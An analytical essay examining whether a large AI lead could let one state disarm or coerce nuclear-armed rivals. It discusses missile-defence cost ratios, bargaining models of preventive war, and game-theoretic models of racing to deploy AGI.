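A good record wouldn't prove that the AI's identifications were reliable enough. Suppose it had identified missile trucks 1,000 times and spies had confirmed every identification. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean a 14 per cent chance of at least one mistake among 52 targets. The record would also come from peacetime, when the other side has good reason to hold back its best decoys and hiding places.

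An article in The Republic of Agora (2025) makes a similar point about AI in a state's own nuclear command. Leaders need guarantees about the worst case, not just good average performance. Researchers can now prove that some AI systems will never fail under standard operating conditions. But these proofs don't cover an enemy trying to fool the system, so they would be of limited help to someone planning a first strike.

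The enemy would have AI too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI may help deceivers more than searchers and work as a "fog of war machine". The enemy might, for example, use AI to splice false images into a satellite feed. If so, the president would have to doubt the AI's data as well as its reasoning.

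These doubts weigh less in a crisis than in peacetime, when the alternative to attacking is continued safety. A president who believed that a Chinese attack was coming anyway might accept an uncertain first strike as the lesser evil, and would be more tempted if an AI were expected to destroy 95 per cent of China's arsenal.

### What would follow for the AI race

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a country that led in AI could outproduce every other country and field the world's best conventional forces, but the United States still couldn't dictate to Russia or China, nor could China dictate to the United States if it led. The political scientist James Fearon reaches much the same conclusion in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that even a state with enormous advantages from AGI could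 not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, because the defender has too many options, from using decoys to keeping its networks off the internet. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Several governments would therefore still be able to deter others from conquering them. Russia, with its 13 submarines and mobile missiles, would have a much more reliable deterrent than North Korea.

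The AI race would also matter less. Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that the race endangers everyone, whoever wins, if AGI undermines deterrence. If deterrence holds, a country that falls behind keeps its independence, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety or sabotage the leader.

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite. It says both sides will race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because the prize is, in theory, the whole world and not racing means certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty. The disagreement is over whether the loser would lose its sovereignty. If its second-strike capability survives, it probably wouldn't, and the Lowy argument fails.

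But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could provoke an attack. Political language does little to calm such fears. For example, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses the phrase "American AI dominance" and compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which put some nations far ahead of the rest.

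### Pressure too small to answer with nuclear weapons

Deterrence may be good at preventing conquest but little else. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides know that a nuclear war would be suicidal, neither will start one over a limited attack, so each may feel freer to make limited attacks.

Recent wars show how much harm a nuclear-armed state may put up with before it uses its weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers, although Russia had long maintained that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. Iran has repeatedly attacked Israel, and India and Pakistan struck deep into each other's territory in May 2025. None of these attacks threatened the attacked country's survival, and Russia kept its submarines and missiles, so the attacks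 don't refute Winter-Levy's argument.

An AI leader could get around deterrence by taking many small steps. Suppose A takes 100 steps against B, such as disabling a port's computers or buying off an ally. A gains 1 from each step and B loses 0.5. At every step A tolerates a 1 per cent risk of war and B only 0.5 per cent, so B gives in every time. By the end B has lost 50, as much as its leaders' survival was worth. B could announce that it will treat the next step as if everything were at stake, but A may not believe it.

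Winter-Levy grants that new kinds of power may get around nuclear weapons, but replies that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have at best a very mixed record of making nuclear-armed states yield on things they care about. He adds that technological superiority doesn't always bring political control, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan. This is fair evidence about the tools states have had so far, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with them.

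Economic overtaking is harder to answer, since the leader needn't attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) imagines that AGI lets economies turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so that larger economies grow faster. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k sets the pace. Take a leader with 60 per cent of world output, growing at 3 per cent a year, and a rest of the world with 40 per cent, growing at 2 per cent. After 30 years the leader has 86 per cent of the total, and after 33 years it has 98 per cent. (The formula gives infinite output four months later, so it can't hold for long.)

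The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution could take it to about 70 per cent. The bigger obstacle is that other countries could copy the technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, for example, and the new machines would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading, though a bloc of allies might manage it against authoritarian states. It calls these ideas speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. It leaves aside whether rivals would use force to prevent this.

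North Korea's defiance doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that a poor nuclear state can refuse orders, not that other countries have to take much notice of it. A country whose share of world output fell to 2 per cent might keep its government and borders but lose nearly all its influence.

The weaker state's deterrent might not last either. A missile shield costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years would take about 0.6 per cent of current American output each year. An economy ten times as large could build ten such shields for the same share, while a rival that had stopped growing struggled to replace its submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's ceiling therefore holds only as long as the weaker state can afford forces that survive. Cheap measures such as decoys would help it hold out for longer, but perhaps not indefinitely.

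### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how quickly threatened states adapt. If one state could field a new tracking system in six months and a rival starting at the same time needed two years to counter it, the rival would be exposed for 18 months.

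*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress has always been slow enough for states to protect their second strikes, but that AI could soon put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead by automating military research. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

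Winter-Levy replies that armies can't absorb inventions as fast as AI might produce them. The attacker would have to test the new system, rewrite its plans and prepare thousands of steps without provoking the other side. This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would lead to a first strike within a month. But bureaucracy slows defenders too, and a defender has to notice the danger before it can respond.

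State B may not notice that state A has gained an advantage. Interceptors and ocean sensors take years to build, and rivals can watch the construction, but they can't see software that extracts more information from existing satellite images. A secret advantage like this would suit a surprise attack but not coercion, because A would have to reveal it to threaten B, and B would then start hiding its weapons better. A would have to either risk an untested first strike or let the advantage lapse. The Modern War Institute expects such leads to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

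A state that fears for its arsenal may drive its missile trucks faster, cut back radio contact with its forces or let junior officers order a launch. Winter-Levy accepts that each of these steps would strengthen deterrence against a first strike but also make an accident more likely.

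## The view that a large AI lead could disarm nuclear rivals

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted because disarming a nuclear rival costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. If AI made weapons far cheaper for one country but not for the others, that country might be able to afford to disarm a rival. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI does most office work and programming, and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. It doesn't assume superintelligence.

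### Six requirements for a first strike

The attacker must simultaneously prevent launch on warning, destroy the rival's submarines at sea, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any missiles that survive. It must also overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral reluctance that has helped stop leaders from using nuclear weapons.

The history of missile defence is good evidence that cost mattered. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes Nike-X, an American system of the 1960s whose short-range interceptors would have hit warheads a few seconds before impact. Each battery would have protected such a small area that a large city might have needed several, and defending the whole country would have been extremely expensive. The United States settled for a smaller system to protect missile silos, and Congress voted to defund it in 1975, the year it became fully operational.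 A later plan to keep thousands of interceptors in orbit ended in 1993. Decoys were another obstacle, since they can fool ground-launched interceptors that meet warheads mid-flight, though a country with enough cheap interceptors could fire at the decoys too.

The nuclear taboo fits the argument less well, since it isn't a matter of money. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles would weaken it. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so they carried very powerful warheads, and planners expected the fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions. Missiles that landed within a few metres of a silo could carry much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. This assumes that leaders object mainly to the number of deaths. Some may object to using nuclear weapons at all, and any leader would worry about the millions who could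 die at home if the strike missed a submarine.

Pimpale expects AI to help most with finding submarines, shooting down surviving missiles and weakening the nuclear taboo. Finding submarines is the hardest case for a theory based on cost, because seawater limits what sensors can detect, however cheap they are.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If state B adds 100 missiles for $100 million, state A has to spend $1 billion to stop them, so A can't win the race unless it is far richer. If AI brings the price of an interceptor down to $100,000 while B still pays $1 million for a missile, A can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

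The interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A large country could still win by outspending a small one, as the United States could outspend Russia, but the smaller country would no longer face a hopeless cost ratio.

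The example also assumes that B's costs don't fall at all, but Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available AI models that are several years behind the best. If these made B's missiles three times cheaper while A's interceptors became ten times cheaper, B would pay about $330,000 for a missile and A would pay $1 million to stop it, still a three-to-one advantage for B. A's advantage depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, and a country that is behind but has fairly good AI might still be able to build missiles for less than its rival spends to stop them.

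On the other hand, A needn't shoot down missiles that it has already destroyed on the ground. Suppose its first strike would destroy nine in ten of B's missiles, and A's own missiles also cost $1 million each. For each missile B adds, A then needs one more missile to attack it and, on average, a tenth of an interceptor. That comes to $2 million at the original prices, so A would break even if its costs halved. This argument is stronger than the one in Pimpale's example because it depends on a much smaller saving. But B would try to hide its new missiles, and A would have to buy a whole interceptor for each one it couldn't find.

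### Where a tenfold saving would have to come from

Pimpale bases his forecast on the claim that building rockets and satellites is largely office work. He cites a 2021 study that ranks aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. A high rank means that AI could affect many of the industry's tasks, but it gives little indication of how much cheaper a rocket would become.

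His better evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies. edgar.tools' *Rocket Lab Corp* lists $320 million for production in 2024, $174 million for research and development, and $132 million for overheads such as finance, legal work and sales. Research and overheads were 49 per cent of the total. For Firefly Aerospace in 2025, edgar.tools lists $129 million for production, $200 million for research and $91 million for overheads, so the share was 69 per cent.

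Pimpale did not make the following check. If research and overheads are a share s of total costs, and AI cuts them by 90 per cent and leaves other costs unchanged, the product costs 1 − 0.9s times as much as before. Its cost falls by a factor of 1.8 with Rocket Lab's figures and 2.6 with Firefly's. The table shows the results for a $10 million interceptor under this assumption and some more generous ones.

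| What becomes cheaper | New price with Rocket Lab's mix of costs | New price with Firefly's mix of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and overheads, by 90% | $5.6 million | $3.8 million |
| Research and overheads, to nothing | $5.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Research, overheads and half of production, by 90% | $3.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Everything, by 90% | $1 million | $1 million |

Even if research and management were free, the interceptor would cost at least three times as much as the missile. This is Amdahl's law applied to costs. The law is a rule from computing that the gain from improving one part of a process is limited by the parts that stay the same. Pimpale applies it to the speed of research, which he expects to depend on how quickly people can run experiments once AI does the thinking.

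Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of office work, through the pay of manufacturing, quality and test engineers and the price of components that other companies had to design and test. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and testing, spread over a small number of sales. He expects larger savings in defence, where companies must produce more paperwork and hire people with security clearances.

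This is a good reason to think the first row of the table is too pessimistic. But research and overheads also include costs other than brainwork. Firefly Aerospace reports that in 2025 it spent $122 million on pay outside production, or 42 per cent of its research and overheads, and $77 million on materials and consumables. If AI removed nine-tenths of that pay and nothing else, Firefly's total costs would fall by about a quarter. Some of the materials are components whose prices would also fall, but rocket companies will still need fuel and metal to test engines.

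The two companies may also be poor guides to the cost of a weapon that a country builds by the thousand. Both spend heavily on developing new products, and mass production would spread such costs over many more units. If research and overheads were only 20 per cent of the cost of an interceptor, cutting them by 90 per cent would lower its total cost by 18 per cent. Mass production would also lower the price in other ways, but those don't depend on AI, so a rival could benefit from them too.

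A tenfold fall therefore requires very large savings in production. Even if research and overheads cost nothing, production would have to become 80 per cent cheaper with Rocket Lab's mix of costs, or about two-thirds cheaper with Firefly's. That might happen if AI transformed the whole supply chain, competition made suppliers pass on the savings, and simulations replaced most physical tests. It would be much more plausible if robots also did the factory work. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't need progress in robotics, but judging by the accounts, it probably does.

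Pimpale's estimates for actual interceptors support the same conclusion. The American interceptors in service cost about $70 million each, according to testimony from 2011. He thinks an efficient private company could build one for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and that AI would bring the cost down to about $3 million. AI would therefore account for a roughly sixfold fall, and better management for the rest. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which AI would hardly make cheaper. With the silo included, the total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold, unless several interceptors shared one silo.

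Interceptors in orbit look much cheaper. Pimpale guesses that AI and mass production could bring them to about $100,000 each, and that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion including launch. That is a small fraction of the more than $800 billion the United States spends on defence each year. Half of the $20 billion is for launch, which would cost that little only if reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit from $1,600 to $100 per kilogram. At today's price, launch alone would cost $160 billion.

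Stopping one missile would also cost far more than one interceptor, because most interceptors in orbit are on the wrong side of the world at any moment. Pimpale estimates that A might need 10,000 of them for each missile that B fires from the same place at about the same time. At $200,000 each, including launch, that is $2 billion per missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure, more than 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, which would still cost over $320 million. A might be able to afford such a shield against one surviving submarine, but B could overwhelm it quite cheaply by firing more missiles together.

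Pimpale calls the fall in costs the "central uncertainty" in his case for missile defence. He adds that building hundreds of thousands of interceptors on schedule depends on practical manufacturing knowledge that people rarely write down and that AI may struggle to acquire.

### Arsenals that only buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and much bolder version of the argument in June 2024. His essay in Situational Awareness predicts that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and that a lead of months might be enough. He expects robots to take over physical labour too, so that factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This would provide the production savings missing from Pimpale's forecast, but it assumes a far more complete economic transformation.

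Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost only 292 people. The comparison is weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent. An army with that success rate would easily win a conventional war, but if A's defences were that good against the 55 warheads B had left in the earlier example, there would still be a 42 per cent chance of at least one getting through.

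*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more cautious about whether a sudden attack would succeed, but reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. It treats disarming a rival just by finding and destroying its weapons as unlikely, and combining attack with missile defence as more plausible. Its main claim is that nuclear weapons only give the weaker state time. Uncertainty about whether a first strike would work deters the leader for a while, and the weaker state can use that time to build forces that are harder to destroy, which give it more time. A state with good AI of its own can keep doing this until technological change slows down, but a state without it falls further behind each time.

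The essay therefore expects a large AI lead to be most dangerous to countries that aren't serious competitors in AI. The United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it reached AGI first, because China has its own AI industry and could respond. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay expects its economy and forces to become obsolete unless China or another country supplies it with chips and models. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, as North Korea does on China for food and coal.

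The slow pace of military purchasing gives some support to this view. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what people now expect by the time that submarine retires. This is a thought experiment, and a century of research might still show that some submarines can't be found. But it shows why a navy that plans decades ahead could be unprepared.

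Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence. They note that nuclear weapons are simple machines and that nobody can hack them directly because they aren't networked. The systems for sending launch orders are a more likely weak point. They think the most common mistake is to underrate how much AI could change, and the next most common is to assume that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything. The cost argument avoids the second mistake better than Aschenbrenner's argument does, because it relies on known kinds of technology and people can check its claims.

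### Leverage without a war

A state has nuclear primacy if it can carry out a first strike without suffering retaliation. It may never need to strike. In the earlier example, A would accept only a 1 per cent risk of war to remove B's leaders, who would accept a 33 per cent risk to survive. If A could cut its loss in such a war from 100 to 1, it would accept a 50 per cent risk, and B would have to give in even when its leaders' survival was at stake.

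Pimpale expects a country in this position to have enormous bargaining power, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the only country left with usable nuclear weapons might demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept this part of the argument, agreeing in the 80,000 Hours summary of their interview that a state could gain unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others if AI did undermine deterrence.

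Pimpale thinks that openly building the power to disarm a rival, as coercion requires, could avoid any loss of life, because a rival that realised it had no chance might surrender. An open buildup would also be less vulnerable to spies than a secret plan for a surprise attack, but it would give the rival years to respond. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to gain this power, and thinks it couldn't easily hide a large missile shield.

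The rival also has to believe the threat. A can't prove that its shield works without a war, and it has good reason to exaggerate. B might refuse A's demands, which would leave A to choose between backing down and launching an attack it had hoped to avoid. Pimpale says that the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, yet it didn't force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. But the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and a future leading country with far better conventional forces might not face that problem. The case shows that primacy doesn't automatically bring obedience, but it doesn't show that such a country would gain little obedience from it.

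### What the weaker state could do

A rival's simplest response is to build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and keep more of them on alert. Pimpale expects this to work in the short term, because the leader would have to expand its own forces until it was sure of destroying the added weapons too. Nuclear missiles are a familiar technology that a country can build in large numbers without advanced AI. In past arms races, both sides faced roughly equal costs, so both eventually had a reason to stop. But if AI makes weapons cheaper for the leader every year, the leader gains by continuing to build.

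A more desperate state could threaten damage that no missile defence would prevent. It might build bombs that maximise fallout and threaten to detonate them on its own territory. Pimpale thinks this could deter even a very advanced country, but most of the fallout would land nearby and kill the weaker state's own people. Its neighbours would have good reason to impose sanctions before a bomb went off. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state might hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to cause a nuclear winter, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. They warn that these measures would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

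The weaker state could also negotiate. If the leading state expects to be much stronger in a few years, it will demand terms that reflect its future strength, so the deal may look absurdly harsh while the two sides still seem close. Pimpale's list of possible concessions includes access to minerals, open markets and claims to resources in space. He thinks the weaker state should usually accept, because the terms will be worse later. But it would be giving up real advantages because of a forecast about AI, and its government might not believe the forecast, or might lose power after signing the deal.

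Finally, it could try to slow the leader's AI programme, for example by restricting its supplies, sabotaging it or attacking its data centres. Pimpale thinks this would work only early on, because destroying the computers would achieve much less once they had trained sufficiently capable AI. A government that takes his argument seriously therefore has to decide whether to act long before it can know how large the leader's advantage will be.

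## The view that fear of losing the race could start a war

A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack while it still has a chance, so a war could start before AI has changed the military balance at all. The risk depends largely on whether the two sides can reach a deal that both prefer to fighting.

### Why states fight wars that cost both sides

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a theory of war has to explain why two sides fight when both would do better to agree in advance on whatever outcome the war would have produced. An agreement would spare them the losses from fighting. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. Each can expect 0.4 from a war, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

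Leaders may be irrational, or may benefit from wars while other people suffer the harm. Fearon sets those cases aside and asks what could stop two rational governments from making a deal. One obstacle is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate both, so neither can take the other's word. Another is the commitment problem, in which one side would later have an incentive to break the deal. The third is an issue that can't be divided, such as which prince sits on a throne. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, because states can usually add side payments or bring in other issues.

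Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible issues are commitment problems too. Two states that can't split a prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

Fearon also argues that preventive war is rational for a declining state only if it can't count on its rising rival's future concessions. A rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer generous concessions, both now and in the future. Historians often say that a declining state attacks because its rival is rising, but this leaves out the rival's response.

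### What a takeoff would change

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies each of these mechanisms to an AI takeoff. Governments mostly keep their agreements because they will have to deal with each other again and can expect punishment if they cheat. A state that took effective control of the world would have no punishment to fear, so other states have little reason to trust its promises beforehand. If AI made attack much easier than defence, the leading state might also attack first, even if it was well ahead, to stop its rivals from developing something dangerous.

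Faster progress would also give states more secrets worth keeping. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count planes and missiles, and that tests of them are often very inaccurate. Hackers might also have secretly broken into one side's systems, which could lead both sides to enter a war expecting to win.

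New issues might be hard to compromise on. Cotton-Barratt imagines one state that wants nobody to build powerful AI and another that is determined to build it, or a quarrel over whether people may create AI systems that can suffer. He agrees with Fearon that such issues rarely cause wars. Even states that disagree over whether to build powerful AI could compromise on a delay or a limit on computing power.

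The remaining dangers come from leaders who are mistaken or selfish. People under stress who don't understand the latest technology will make more errors, and some may wrongly conclude that they have to attack. A dictator who hopes to rule through AI, without needing other people's support, has less reason to care that a nuclear war would be unpopular. Elected leaders may start to think that voters will no longer decide their future. Powell gives a simple model of a related problem, in which a ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war. The faction may then prefer a large share of what the war leaves behind to a smaller share of what would exist without it. National pride would make matters worse, because some deals that could prevent a war might require countries to give up some sovereignty.

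Cotton-Barratt divides these dangers into "fundamental instability" and "failure to navigate". Under fundamental instability, no peaceful arrangement is in every side's interest to keep, so even perfectly wise leaders might fight. This could happen if one state were about to overpower everyone else and had no way to promise that it wouldn't. In a failure to navigate, an arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping does exist, but leaders miss it. They might hold out for better terms than their position justifies, or the only workable deal might be too complicated and unfamiliar for them to build trust in it quickly enough. Wiser leaders could avoid this. Cotton-Barratt expects a takeoff to increase both dangers and thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to prevent.

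### When a declining state attacks

A version of Powell's model can locate the boundary between the two dangers. Suppose A's AI programme is making it stronger, and everything in dispute between A and B is worth 1. A wins with probability p if they fight now, and with a higher probability p′ if they fight next year. The damage from war equals a share d of what is at stake for B and a share r for A. Both sides give this year a weight of 1 − δ and all later years together a weight of δ.

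If B attacks now, it can expect 1 − p − d. If it waits, the most A can offer is everything this year. From next year on, A won't accept less than it could get by fighting, which is p′ − r, so B can count on at most 1 − p′ + r. Weighting the two periods makes waiting worth at most 1 − δp′ + δr. B therefore attacks if

δp′ − p > d + δr.

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures the losses from war. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 95 per cent, and δ is 0.95. The left side is 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.40. Even if A gives up everything this year, the year counts for only 5 per cent of the total, too little to make up for what B will lose later. If A and B would each lose 10 per cent of the stake by fighting, the right side is about 0.20, and B attacks.

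In Powell's own version, fighting destroys a single share d of the stake, rather than imposing a separate cost on each side. The condition becomes δp′ − p > d / (1 − d). With the same numbers, B attacks if the war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the stake.

The table uses the condition with separate costs to show how much depends on speed.

| Rise in A's chance of winning over one year | δp′ − p | B attacks if war costs each side less than |
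|---|---|---|
| 50% to 95% | 0.40 | 21% of the stake |
| 50% to 70% | 0.17 | 8% of the stake |
| 50% to 55% | 0.02 | 1% of the stake |
| 50% to 52% | Below zero | B never attacks |

If A gained five percentage points a year for nine years, it would end up as strong as in the first row, but B would hardly ever have a reason to fight, because each year A could give B enough to make up for that year's small shift. A takeoff is dangerous in this model because power shifts faster than A can compensate B.

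Powell shows that the same logic covers pre-emptive attacks. Suppose a state's chance of winning rises by f if it strikes first and falls by f if its enemy does. A government that negotiates then gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as a new weapon would. If d is the share of the stake that war destroys, then when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, no division of the stake is one that both sides prefer to striking first. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, this happens once 2f, the difference in a state's chance of winning between striking first and being struck first, exceeds 25 percentage points. AI that helped whoever attacked first could therefore cause a war between two states that were equally good at AI.

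Concessions can also shift power if they help the recipient win wars. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, which give whoever holds them a military advantage, as do advanced chips and AI models. A might try to reassure B by sharing chips or models, but this would strengthen B and could give A reason to fear B instead. In Powell's model, concessions that shift the balance of power gradually don't lead to war, but one that causes a large, sudden shift can. By that reasoning, it would be safer for A to ship chips in small batches than to hand over a complete copy of its best model.

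### Nuclear war costs more than the prize

The left side of the condition can never be greater than 1, because p′ and δ can't be. If the two sides' costs add up to clearly more than the whole stake, B never starts a war on purpose, however fast A is rising. The costs of nuclear war are easily that high. In the earlier example, B's leaders valued their survival at 50 and put the loss from a nuclear war at 100, so d alone is 2, and surrendering everything would be better for them than fighting. Similarly, in Powell's own version, a state never attacks if the war would destroy more than half of what is at stake.

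Some leaders might care so much about losing that the test no longer holds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race might think the same way. But in this model, thinking defeat slightly worse than nuclear war isn't enough. Even with power shifting as fast as in the first row of the table, the leaders of both A and B would have to consider defeat nearly five times as bad as a nuclear war, because an attack might fail and A would make large concessions to avoid one.

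The danger is greater if B can attack without making nuclear war certain. It might fire conventional missiles at A's data centres, sabotage their power supply or blockade the ports through which A gets its chips. Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 5 per cent of the stake in such an attack, and the attack has a probability q of setting off a nuclear war in which each loses twice the stake. Each side's expected loss, as a share of the stake, is then 0.05 + 2q. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 95 per cent, B attacks as long as q is below about 8 per cent. B would therefore accept, in a single decision, a risk of nuclear war up to roughly 30 times the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe in the 2024 survey.

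If AI leads to a deliberate nuclear war while both sides can still retaliate, it will probably be a failure to navigate, since almost any deal would have been better. A limited attack, however, might be the best choice available to a government that understood its position perfectly, and it could then escalate in ways nobody had chosen.

The figure of 8 per cent is probably too high, because the model treats any attack as settling the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly criticise commitment-problem theories for not explaining how fighting solves the problem unless one side is wiped out. If B destroys A's data centres, A can build new ones and hide them better, and may trust B even less. If each raid delayed A by only two years, B would have to keep attacking, and three raids with a 5 per cent risk each would carry a 14 per cent risk in total. A government that expected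 this would need a much better reason to launch the first raid.

On the other hand, waiting may be worse for B than the condition allows. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state may fight even if power isn't shifting, because paying for defences forever would cost more than trying to get rid of the threat. A nuclear state with a stagnant economy would be in this position if it had to keep replacing submarines and buying decoys to stay ahead of A's sensors. The damage from a nuclear war would still be a strong reason not to attack, but the state would grow more willing to take risks every year.

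Better information wouldn't always help either. Learning the truth should calm two governments that are about to fight because each overestimates itself, but it may persuade them to fight if the trouble is a commitment problem. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If a spy proved to B that A was six months from overwhelming superiority, B might also become more willing to fight.

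### Racing towards a disaster that both sides fear

The condition assumes that A will rise. If going fast were dangerous for everyone, A might be expected to slow down, and B would then have less to fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a reason why A might not slow down.

Two states in Tan's model are racing to deploy AGI. The winner pays a cost I and gets a prize V, of which the loser receives a share S. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Deploying first is therefore worth

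(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D.

An AGI disaster would harm both states equally whichever deployed first, so the risk of one doesn't affect whether a state prefers to be first or second. If the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, a safe AGI is worth 50 to the first state to deploy and nothing to the other, deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 100, then the expected payoff is −26 for deploying first and −50 for coming second. Both states therefore race, even though each expects a net loss if it wins.

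Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 2 to 102. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the region would run from 2 to 1,002, so greater danger makes reckless deployment rational in more cases. Greater danger can also make states more eager to race. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40 per cent chance, it gains an extra 20 from going first when a disaster means a loss of 100, and an extra 200 when the loss is 1,000.

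Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives. Waiting is then worth about zero, and a first strike with an even chance of success makes sense only if the prize is above 102. If the harm from a disaster rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,002. Fear of nuclear war therefore restrains both sides in a way that fear of dangerous AI does not.

The result assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that AGI would let the winner dominate the loser in every domain. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would deny that the winner could do this, at least to a loser whose nuclear forces can still retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else, and points out that if it couldn't, the losers might catch up over time.

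However, changing this assumption has little effect on the model. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the suicide region runs from 4 to 136. It disappears only when the loser's share reaches 49.5 per cent, because the model's deployment cost is so low that even a small advantage to the winner is worth racing for.

Tan's model also makes a less obvious but more important assumption, that a rival will deploy AGI whatever happens. A state that loses the race to a safe AGI gets zero, as does a state that waits in a nuclear standoff, so total domination by a rival has the same payoff as simple survival. The two cases differ only because a state that holds back from deploying AGI still suffers its rival's accidents. If both states waited, both would get zero, which is much better than −26. Tan acknowledges a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the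 harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first, but replies that the study models the period before a race begins, whereas his model starts with the race under way. The suicide region therefore describes two states that have given up on restraining each other well, but it doesn't show that they had to give up.

Tan's states also have only two options, to deploy or to wait, but a nuclear-armed B could threaten to attack if A deploys. The harm to A from that attack would appear in only one of the two lines, so it wouldn't cancel out. Tan proposes a similar but nonviolent deterrent, a large deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed an AGI without safety certification. A military threat might also make A more cautious, but B might have to carry it out.

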